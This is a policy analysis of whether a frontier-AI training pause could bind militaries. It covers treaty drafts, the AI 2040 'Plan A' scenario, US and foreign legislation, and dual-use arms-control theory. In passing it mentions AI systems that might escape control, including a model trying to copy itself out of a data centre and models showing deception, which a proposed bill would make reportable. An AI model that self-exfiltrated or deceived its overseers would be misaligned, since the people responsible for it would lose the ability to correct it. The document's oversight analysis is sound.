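If Congress passed a threshold pause, the Pentagon would have to stop training frontier models but the Chinese military would not. People who want to bind both armed forces therefore need a treaty. The fullest draft is by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that fears human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence before learning how to control it.

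### Why the owner makes little difference

A modern model's behaviour comes from training, which sets billions of numbers inside the model, rather than from code that engineers write line by line. Nobody can read those numbers well enough to know what the model will do in a new situation. This is also true in military laboratories, so transferring a model from a company to the armed forces would not make it easier to control.

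A government project would face many of the same hazards as a company, though it might keep its secrets better. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a single central project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at all kinds of mental work) should prepare for the discovery of unacceptable risks, the theft of its model and "internal power grabs". A power grab seems, if anything, more dangerous in an organisation that also has weapons.

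Who owns an AI system matters more if the pause is instead meant mainly to stop terrorists from using AI to make a biological weapon. A supporter of that pause could reasonably let an army continue its research in secure facilities.

A pause that bound only companies might also send frontier researchers to the Pentagon, which would not need many of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They cite David Luan, the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory in 2025, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. If he is roughly right, an exempt military programme could rebuild much of frontier AI research with a few hundred hires and enough chips.

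Scher and colleagues think the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips, even under a treaty that forbids it. A military exemption would make secret work legal, so a rival would have to plan for the most capable laboratory it could imagine. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state-run AI sites probably did not exist yet, which is a reason to bind armed forces early, before they have such sites to protect.

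### What the draft treaty asks of a state

Under Article IV, each government promises to "not conduct training runs above these thresholds" and not to let anyone else in its jurisdiction do so. A pause that bound only companies would keep only the second promise. The article does not list defence among its exceptions. A defence ministry could apply for an exception under the catch-all for other activities "deemed safe", but the US Defense Department would then need the Chinese government's consent.

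Article II treats any unauthorised training run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a ministry could not defend one by explaining its purpose.

The chip rules might be harder for an army to accept than the training limits. Article V requires each government to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments have 120 days to submit a register of locations and serial numbers, and must give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Military sites are not exempt. Article X requires the treaty's technical body to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to Washington and Beijing, so each would receive a fairly complete inventory of the other's military AI computing.

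Article VII accommodates secrecy at sensitive sites, where the technical body can rely more on automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less access. Scher and colleagues had armies and intelligence agencies in mind, and they admit that other members may find the arrangement unfair. But if the technical body cannot get enough assurance about what a site's chips are doing, the owner has to switch them off.

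Article VIII restricts research into better AI chips, better training methods for general-purpose models, and ways to spread training across many small sites. A government may not fund, buy or host any work that the technical body prohibits, so a defence agency could not pay a university to do it. Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers in neighbouring fields and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

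Even so, the draft leaves armed forces a good deal.

| Military activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Running existing models | Allowed; clusters above 16 H100s must be in declared, monitored sites |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without a report |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only approved methods |
| Retraining an older model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
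| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned unless the technical body grants an exception and neither government vetoes it |
| Research on one application, such as a drone's vision | Apparently allowed if it does not advance general capabilities |
| Using AI in weapons | No specific rule |

The entry on drones is an inference. The draft's own examples of permitted research, such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation, are civilian, and the draft neither includes nor excludes military research.

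A ministry could train a small vision model on 16 undeclared H100s in about a week without telling anyone. Reaching the limit of 10²⁴ operations on the same chips would take two years. An army would therefore mainly lose the next generation of general models and much of the privacy of its data centres.

The enforcement articles look weaker than the rules they are meant to enforce. A government can request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, and the host must open the site within 24 hours of approval. But approval requires consensus on an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own base.

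A refusal would look like guilt, and the other government might then turn to Article XII. Under this article, a state with credible evidence of a violation may sabotage AI projects, seize chips or, as a last resort, attack AI hardware, and the other members promise not to retaliate. Such a threat might deter a small country, but it seems very unlikely that either nuclear power would keep its promise not to retaliate after a strike on its own territory.

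### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, sets out a different bargain, which the group calls Plan A. It describes what the group thinks governments should do and is not a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers."

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, summarises it in *Introducing Plan A*. In the late 2020s an American president proposes joint control of AI and China accepts. The two countries take control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them all to "whitesites", licensed data centres that each side can audit. Companies keep training better models under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s the countries pause when AI is roughly as capable as the most gifted humans, and use those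 systems to work out how to control stronger ones. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

Alexander's summary mentions no military exemption, but the planners do assume that someone will cheat. They estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and suppose that China hides the rest and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. They calculate that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage this way, so the deal has to achieve its purpose before then.

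Scher and colleagues propose a stricter halt to development, lasting decades if necessary, and rely on inspectors, spies and whistleblowers to find a hidden programme. Under Plan A, armed forces would not have to wait as long, and the plan can still work despite some cheating if the calculation is right.

Plan A requires more of governments on nuclear weapons. Around 2040, once the planners are confident that AI systems are safe, governments would give those systems the final say over nuclear weapons. Political leaders would still make day-to-day policy, but an AI could refuse to launch. In November 2024 the United States and China agreed to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons, so Plan A ends by reversing one of the few commitments they have made to each other on military AI.

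A discovery that made powerful AI very cheap to train would threaten either scheme. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement considered a stricter version of Plan A, in which American and Chinese officials work inside each other's laboratories and keep new methods secret. The commenter pointed out that both governments would learn of the discovery, and each could then use it without the other knowing. The draft by Scher and colleagues has the same problem, because it requires governments to report accidental discoveries to the technical body, which must share them with Washington and Beijing. Publishing the discovery would end the two governments' privileged position, but it would also give everyone else the method.

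### How the pause would end

The draft treaty sets no end date for the limits that armed forces would have to accept. Scher and colleagues suggest that members might lift them once researchers have spent years successfully solving control problems and agree that their methods work.

Earlier treaties offer little guidance on how a pause should end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None specified conditions under which the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly covered states that wanted to leave early. Finke recommends a fixed term, after which an organisation set up at the start would specify the conditions for resuming development safely.

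The proposals also differ on how easily a state could leave. Scher and colleagues require a departing state to give 12 months' notice and to surrender or disable its large chip clusters before leaving. Finke suggests four months' notice, because the fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build and members might need to respond to a country outside the agreement. Finke also assumes that members cannot switch off one another's chips, so little besides reputation would hold them to the deal.

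An army would surely prefer Finke's terms, but they make its promise weaker. Because it would have to give only four months' notice, it would have good reason to keep a team and a training plan ready. Finke sees a similar danger in a fixed term, since AI developers who expected it to lapse could spend the end of it preparing to race.

### Whether armies would open their doors

States have seldom let rivals into the programmes they value most. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving certain missile plants, but they could not go inside the plants. Scher and colleagues say that perimeter checks like these would give only clues about a data centre, and that verification would probably need some combination of cameras, monitoring devices on the chips and inspectors inside the building. Their proposed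 treaty would therefore demand more access than the missile treaty did, and to a technology with far more uses.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from the University of Pennsylvania, concludes that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI. It proposes alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian applications. Armed forces would not have to admit inspectors under this arrangement, but someone would have to decide how to classify models that serve both purposes.

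Such a pause also faces domestic obstacles. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A assumes a president can reorganise the country's computing and bind it for a decade. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, and courts would hear the property claims. The objection applies at least as strongly to the restrictions proposed by Scher and colleagues, which could last much longer.

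Supporters of a comprehensive pause answer that governments could start small. Scher and colleagues sketch a sequence that begins with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The next steps are secure communication channels, yearly confidential disclosures about the most consequential AI systems, and advance notice of large training runs. The two countries would negotiate training limits and test ways of checking them only after those steps. Armies would not have to admit foreign inspectors at the start, and each side could see how the other behaved before taking larger risks.

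Small steps may also never lead to the full treaty, which depends on both governments fearing that they would lose control of AI. A leader who believed that a secret superintelligence would destroy its own builder would have no reason to build one. But both leaders would have to believe this about their own laboratories, because one who thought only foreign scientists were reckless would still be tempted to cheat. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025.

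China may have another motive to agree, since Alexander argues that an enforced tie would suit it because it is behind. A ceiling that both countries raise together would also address its objection to a freeze that preserves the American lead. But the United States would be giving up that lead, so Washington may be harder to persuade than Beijing.

### How far the talks have got

After meeting President Xi Jinping in Washington in late September 2026, President Trump told reporters that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he would rather not open American AI to China while the United States led by "at least a year", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Xi said that AI must develop under human control, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

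The summit produced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry added that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, but gave few details. Bessent expected the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, to advance the dialogue and include an exchange on "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026).

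The incident channel resembles part of the second step in Scher and colleagues' sequence, but the two leaders skipped the declaration that should have come first. It is also unclear whether the channel would cover military laboratories. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Those rules would not cover an accident in a defence laboratory, which the other country would hear about only if the government chose to tell it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may already be close to the most that the relationship can support.

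*Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggested building on the 2024 nuclear agreement with an official dialogue about military uses of AI. The new dialogue could cover military uses, but neither government has announced that it will.

Talks on autonomous weapons have gone on longer and have also produced little. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. Its review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026, and 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations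 the month before the conference.

Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed formal treaty negotiations, and about 100 countries supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure also led to some formal sessions being cancelled, according to InfoCom's Greek report *ΟΗΕ* (2026), and some observers now want states to consider a process outside the convention.

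These talks concern how weapons select and attack targets, so even a strong treaty would not restrict frontier training. They do offer some evidence of how willing armed forces are to accept limits on AI. Scher and colleagues avoid the problem of 128 vetoes by giving the decisions to two governments, but one of them opposed binding rules in Geneva.

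## Whether the law can bind a government's own AI programmes

Even if the United States and China agreed to limit their armed forces, each would need domestic rules that its own military had to obey. Existing AI laws mostly exclude military work, and the American bills that would restrict AI research are vaguer about the Pentagon than they first appear.

### Exemptions in Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit exemption. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" by any type of organisation, so the exemption covers private contractors as well as armies.

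The scope of the exemption depends largely on the word "exclusively". If a company builds a system that finds vehicles in satellite images and sells it only to an army, the Act does not apply. If a flood-relief agency later borrows the system, even briefly, recital 24 makes the agency responsible for ensuring that it complies. A company that sells the same chatbot to hospitals and a defence ministry has to comply from the start, but the ministry's use stays exempt.

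The EU AI Act's military exemption mentions only "AI systems". The Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models inside them, and it presumes that any such model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. Developers must test these models and report serious incidents. Lawyers could argue about whether those duties apply to a model trained solely for an army, but they would not make anyone stop training. The EU could not easily extend a pause to armed forces either, because its founding treaty leaves national security as "the sole responsibility of each Member State", so each of the 27 countries would have to bind its own forces.

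The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the convention. Under Article 3(2), governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security, though they should still respect international law and democratic institutions. According to the explanatory report, the convention covers dual-use systems to the extent that they have purposes unrelated to national security. The convention would also be a poor basis for a pause because Article 3(3) excludes most research on systems not yet available for use.

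China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, have no military exemption, but one is hardly necessary because Article 2 applies them only to services for the public in mainland China. It excludes organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, such as a People's Liberation Army laboratory or a private company with an unreleased model. The measures would apply to a chatbot that the army released to the public, but not to a private copy of a commercial chatbot that it took for its own use.

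A separate statute, the Data Security Law, leaves rules on military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. A civilian regulator enforcing a pause would probably have no authority over the armed forces. Xi Jinping chairs the commission and could order them to stop without any new law, but outsiders would have no independent court or opposition party to confirm that they had obeyed.

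### Whether "no person or entity" includes the Pentagon

The Sanders-Casar bill would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, according to the sponsors' section-by-section summary, as reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). That threshold is a tenth of California's and about a fiftieth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 already exceeded it in 2023. If the bill counts a model's original training, as California's law does, retraining a commercial frontier model on surveillance reports would also exceed the threshold. The Pentagon would have to stop such work only if the bill binds it.

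The sponsors say that "no person or entity" may develop superintelligence, but American courts would not automatically read that phrase to include the government. The Dictionary Act, which supplies default meanings for federal statutes, defines "person" to include individuals and companies and does not mention governments. In *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court applied a long-standing presumption that "person" does not include the government unless the text or context of a law shows that Congress meant to include it.

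There is a reasonable argument that it would give way here. Since "person" already includes companies, "entity" ought to add something, and courts dislike readings that make a word redundant. *Nardone v. United States* (1937) also supports this argument. Prosecutors wanted to use federal agents' wiretaps against liquor smugglers, although a statute provided that "no person" could intercept a message and divulge it without the sender's permission. The Supreme Court held that the ban applied to the agents, reasoning that general words in a law meant to prevent wrongdoing can cover the government too.

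The penalties suggest that the bill does not bind the government. In Sanders and Casar's summary, "persons" go to prison and "entities" face the corporate death penalty, so the two words may mean people and companies. The Department of Defense has no corporate charter to revoke. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes the possible prisoners as certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly break the law, and an Air Force colonel fits neither description well. The sponsors' release, as the Orlando Advocate reprinted it, gives the bill's purpose as stopping "AI oligarchs". The Court in *Nardone* also accepted that the presumption protects the government's established powers, and developing weapons is clearly one of them.

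A court would probably hold that the bill does not bind federal agencies unless its definitions name them. The summary has no such definition, but one would be easy to write. The Clean Water Act, for example, expressly requires federal departments to follow the same pollution rules as everyone else.

The question of whether a pause binds the Pentagon might never reach a court. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel would probably answer it first, and executive agencies treat the office's opinions as binding. The office could conclude that the Pentagon was free to continue, and it could keep that opinion secret.

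### Bills on data centres and on military uses

Another Sanders bill may cover military sites by accident. In March 2026 he introduced S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), in the U.S. Senate. It would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs and the local effects of such sites. The bill has no defence exemption and does not refer to military sites. Under its central sentence, construction "may not commence or proceed", and the ban is not addressed to any "person". On that wording, a new Pentagon data centre would be illegal.

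Other parts of the bill suggest that Sanders was thinking only of commercial sites. The Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre, covering its energy use, cooling chemicals, noise and number of jobs, along with a certificate that it had received no federal subsidy. A Pentagon site could not meet that condition because it runs entirely on federal money. Publishing its energy use would also give rival states a fair estimate of how many chips the site held.

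The Energy Department would be an awkward inspector because it runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories. El Capitan, a liquid-cooled supercomputer at its Livermore laboratory, draws about 30 megawatts, and the bill's definition covers liquid-cooled sites above 20 megawatts. The department would therefore be policing upgrades to its own machine. It could issue subpoenas and inspect sites, but the bill sets no penalty for building during the moratorium. The moratorium would stop only construction, so anyone with an existing data centre could keep training models there.

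Several Democratic senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand, Elissa Slotkin and Adam Schiff, have proposed limits on how the Pentagon uses AI. These proposals name the department they restrict, so they avoid the problem of the word "person". Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in June, is the most detailed. It would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to choose nuclear targets or launch nuclear weapons, and would restrict how it uses AI to analyse information about people in the United States. A very senior official would have to approve "high-consequence" applications, such as support for lethal targeting, after tests and a legal review. The Pentagon would have to tell the Armed Services Committees 15 days before it first used a new category of such applications, or up to 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances.

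Gillibrand's bill would not let the Pentagon "develop, procure, field, or employ" autonomous weapons, with exceptions such as supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks. But none of the bill's main provisions limits the size or capability of the general-purpose models the Pentagon may train.

A shorter bill, S. 4113, would limit the use of AI in nuclear launches, domestic monitoring and lethal force. It also declares that the Pentagon "must aggressively adopt" AI to keep its military lead, according to CongressDocket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. Some House members want to go further in promoting adoption, and in June the House Rules Committee (2026) published a proposed amendment that would require the Pentagon's digital and AI office to prepare for artificial general intelligence.

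| Bill | Main limits | What the Pentagon could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence; training above 10²⁵ operations | Probably train frontier models itself |
| Data-centre moratorium (S. 4214) | New and upgraded AI data centres | Train models in the data centres it has |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (S. 4656) | Some military uses; most autonomous weapons | Train general-purpose models of any size |
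| S. 4113 | Some military uses | Train general-purpose models of any size |

So none of these bills would clearly pause frontier training by the military. Congress has the constitutional power to impose such a pause, since it makes the rules for the armed forces and controls their funding. A president might object that a ban interfered with his role as commander-in-chief, but that argument is much stronger for battlefield decisions than for a research programme.

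### How enforcement works against a company

A regulator first has to know which companies are training which systems. Federal reporting is still largely voluntary. In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make cooperation mandatory. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the Energy Department would have 90 days to set up mandatory testing for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and developers who did not cooperate would be fined at least $1 million a day. The minimum fine comes to $365 million a year, which a leading AI company might decide to pay.

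Licensing gives the regulator more control because an official doesn't have to show that a particular training run is dangerous before stopping it. Any unlicensed run is illegal, and the company has to make the case for going ahead. The charters in the Sanders-Casar bill would work this way once the initial pause had ended.

If a licensed company's model turned out to be dangerous, the regulator would need to stop the work quickly. The FRONTIER Act would provide for suspension orders. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the new department could have a system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled, Tom's Guide reports. A company could challenge such an order in court but would normally have to obey it unless a judge put it on hold.

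Criminal penalties are meant to deter people who would treat fines as a business expense. An executive willing to gamble with shareholders' money may still be unwilling to risk 20 years in prison. The government could also seize intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation. But a poorly defined crime weakens the threat. Courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what they forbid, and a defence lawyer could find many ambiguities in the Sanders-Casar definition of superintelligence. A limit of 10²⁵ operations is far clearer.

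Companies would probably also invoke the First Amendment. In 2000, a federal appeals court held in a dispute over encryption exports that computer source code is protected speech. A pause on large training runs could still survive, because it would limit an activity regardless of the ideas the code or model expressed. Courts usually uphold such a law if it serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. They also tend to defer to the government on national security, as the Supreme Court did in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) when it upheld a law forcing the sale of TikTok's American business.

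A ban on publishing research would be much harder to defend, because it would target particular information and silence people before they spoke. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict better training methods, and American scientists who wanted to publish such methods would have a far better legal case than a company that wanted to run more chips.

A military exemption would also let challengers ask why the government was still training AI above the limit if doing so might kill everyone. In free-speech cases, judges sometimes treat a large gap in a law as a sign that its stated purpose is not the real one. But in the TikTok case, the Court accepted that Congress need not address every part of a problem at once, so the exemption alone would probably not lead a court to strike down the pause.

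### Why the same tools weaken against a classified programme

The Pentagon keeps its most sensitive work in special access programmes, which only people on an approved list may know about. An inspector from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would need a security clearance and a place on that list, which the Pentagon controls. A legal duty to report such work to the department would do little if its staff were not allowed to receive the reports.

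Licences and suspension orders depend on one party being able to overrule the other. But the secretary of defence and the secretary of the new department would both work for the president, who could settle a dispute between them in private. Criminal law has the same weakness, because prosecutors also answer to the president, and he can pardon federal crimes.

Private lawsuits are not a reliable substitute. In 1981 the Supreme Court considered whether the Navy had to publish an environmental study of a depot in Hawaii that could hold nuclear weapons. The Navy would neither confirm nor deny that it planned to store any there. The Court concluded that the law applied to the Navy but that judges could not examine whether it had complied.

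The dispute over Area 51, the secret Air Force site in Nevada, came out slightly better. In the 1990s former workers and two widows alleged that the Air Force had burned toxic waste there in open pits, in breach of a waste law that binds federal agencies. After they sued, the Environmental Protection Agency inspected the site, but the workers never saw what it found. President Clinton exempted the site from disclosing classified information about pollution, and an appeals court ended the case against the Air Force in 1998 because it could not continue without revealing state secrets. A pause that bound the Pentagon could easily lead to the same result, with civilian inspectors allowed in but their findings kept secret.

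### What Congress could still do

Congress's best tool is its control over funding, and it has used that power to stop weapons research before. In 1993 it barred the energy secretary from conducting, or arranging for others to conduct, research that could lead to a new nuclear weapon with a yield below five kilotons. The ban lasted ten years, until the Bush administration persuaded Congress to repeal it, partly by arguing that it discouraged scientists from exploring new ideas. That argument suggests that the laboratories had taken the ban seriously. But nuclear weapons research was easier to control than AI research because so few institutions could do it.

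Cutting off funds does not always end a programme. In 2003 Congress stopped paying for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search huge collections of personal data for signs of terrorism. But in a classified part of the budget, it still allowed some of the tools to be used against foreign targets. In 2006 Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that parts of the project had moved to a research office at the National Security Agency under new names. An AI programme could survive in much the same way if Congress cut one budget line without banning the activity itself.

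The defence committees should at least know that a special access programme exists, because the Pentagon has to notify them and then wait 30 days before starting one. For the most sensitive programmes, the defence secretary can waive full reporting and tell only the chair and senior minority member of each of four committees. Those eight people would have to judge whether a training run broke the pause, with little expert help and unable to discuss it in public.

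The Pentagon's inspector general can investigate classified work. The secretary of defense may block an investigation to protect national security, but must explain the decision to Congress. The president can also remove inspectors general, and Trump dismissed the Pentagon's along with more than a dozen others in January 2025.

Whistleblowers might be the hardest part of the system for a president to control. A frontier training run needs hundreds of people, some of whom may have joined a company because they worried about AI safety. Employees and contractors in intelligence work can take an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general. If they went to a newspaper instead, they could go to prison. But under a pause with a military exemption, the training itself would be legal, so a worried engineer could complain only about how the managers ran it.

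### A paused company with a classified contract

Suppose a company is halfway through a training run of 4×10²⁶ operations when Congress passes the Sanders-Casar pause. The company stops, but a month later it signs a classified contract to finish the same model for the Pentagon in a sealed section of the same data centre.

This would be legal under a pause that exempted defence work. It probably would not be under the Sanders-Casar wording, since the company is plainly an "entity" and a contract cannot authorise what a statute forbids. The Supreme Court has held since 1940 that contractors can share the government's immunity only for work the government had valid authority to order. But inspectors might never get past the sealed door, and the Justice Department would have to prosecute a company for doing what the Pentagon had asked. The company could argue that officials had assured it the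 work was lawful. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that Congress has repeatedly renewed, might also help it. Presidents have used the Act to make companies put defence orders first, and it protects companies from penalties for obeying.

A cautious Pentagon lawyer would instead suggest that the government lease the building, take ownership of the partly trained model and put the researchers on the federal payroll for a year. The same people would run the same code on the same chips, but the developer would now be a federal agency, which the bill probably does not bind.

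Gillibrand's bill would give Congress some idea of what was happening if the company remained a contractor. If the model tried to copy itself out of the data centre, the company would have 72 hours to tell the Pentagon. It would have a week to report other worrying behaviour, such as deception or automated research towards more powerful AI, and the Pentagon would then have another week to inform the Armed Services Committees. Training the model would not itself be a reportable incident. The reporting duties would apply only to companies that supply a "frontier" model, and the secretary of defence would decide which models qualify.

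The contract would also distort competition. Under standard defence procurement rules, a contractor usually keeps ownership of the software it writes and the government gets a licence to use it. When the pause ended, the contractor could have a finished frontier model while its rivals restarted from where they had stopped. Every large developer would therefore want a classified contract, and the companies that did not get one would have good reason to lobby against the pause.

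Congress could close both routes with a rule, based on the 1993 nuclear ban, barring the Pentagon from training a model above the limit or arranging for anyone else to do so. It could also forbid companies to sell any model they had trained for the government during the pause. The sales ban would be much easier to enforce, because commercial releases are public and rivals would be quick to complain.

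## Whether military AI can be separated from the research being paused

A selective pause requires officials to separate military AI work from everything else. How well anyone could draw that line depends on the technology.

### Vaynman and Volpe's theory

States have limited some dual-use weapons but failed to limit others. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe trace much of the difference to two properties of the technology (*Dual Use Deception*, 2023).

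Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use of a technology from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship because it has heavy guns and armour. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so a treaty that allows power stations needs inspectors inside the plant.

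The other property is integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. An inspector at a nuclear plant learns little beyond the country's nuclear programme, but one at a drone factory might learn about many other weapons and commercial products, so the host country has more to lose by allowing the inspection.

States can often work around one of these problems. But if a technology is both hard to distinguish and highly integrated, they need close inspections and cannot accept them. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone". They examined 24 weapon technologies, which made 29 cases because some changed category over time.

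| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Examples | Cases with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | Long-range rockets since 1970 | 2 of 2 |
| Easy to tell apart | High | Warships, aircraft | 16 of 16, including 3 imposed on defeated countries |
| Hard to tell apart | Low | Nuclear and chemical technology | 3 of 6 |
| Hard to tell apart | High | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970 | 1 of 5 |

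The one agreement in the bottom row is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system.

Rockets are the most persuasive case because missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart while the two rivals stayed the same. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Spy satellites had also improved by then, but Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that stressed the physical differences between missiles and space rockets.

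By contrast, the peaceful and military uses of spacecraft were hard to separate. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, but the Americans could not find an acceptable way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless.

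### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, and a general-purpose model does score badly on almost every criterion. The model is a file of numbers, and a hospital and a military headquarters can hold identical copies from the same training run. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* likewise describes the gap between civilian and military applications as unusually small across AI research as a whole. Civilian and military deployments differ more, since armed forces run models on classified networks, but outsiders cannot see those networks.

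Converting a commercial model for government use is also quick. Anthropic produced Claude Gov by making small changes to Claude, a finished commercial product. *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*, published by Hindustan Times in July 2025, reports that ordinary Claude might refuse a document with classified markings. Anthropic adjusted Claude Gov to accept such documents and improved its command of languages that government users need.

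However, AI was not one of the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe left out anything that only supports or improves weapons, so their conclusion about AI is an extrapolation. They say most of the excluded technologies would also have been hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and no agreement limits them. But they add that states had little to gain from limiting those technologies, so the absence of agreements is poor evidence that an AI agreement would fail.

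The theory also concerns agreements that restrict military use and leave civilian use alone. A selective pause would restrict civilian research and leave military work alone, but it needs the same line between the two. A threshold pause doesn't need that line, because a training run of 10²⁵ operations breaks the limit whether the customer is a hospital or an army. The 1922 Washington naval treaty similarly limited battleships by tonnage. A threshold therefore helps with distinguishability, although inspectors would still have to tell training from other work on the same chips, which is a problem for verification. It does nothing about integration, because inspectors at a military data centre would still see a lot that its owner wanted to hide.

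Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with such technologies instead of what they possess, for example by banning AI-driven attacks on power grids. They acknowledge that states could then respond only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable for cyberattacks, but it would not satisfy anyone who wants a pause because they fear that developers might lose control of a system during training.

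### Who builds the AI that armed forces use

The American military gets its general-purpose models almost entirely from companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to the Pentagon's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. The eight were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some of these networks hold information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

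GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and later added versions of ChatGPT and Grok. By May, users had set up hundreds of thousands of AI agents. The reported user figures are not quite consistent. About nine months after the launch, ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* reported that 1.7 million of more than 3 million personnel had used it at least once, which is fewer than the 2 million a week that Stanley mentioned in September. By either figure, at least roughly half the department has tried it.

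*The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* (BGR) reports that some service members doubted the platform could do much beyond memos, slides and award citations. Emil Michael nevertheless calls warfighting the Pentagon's main focus, according to *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command used Claude in the opening strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, for tasks including intelligence assessments and target identification. Hours earlier, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

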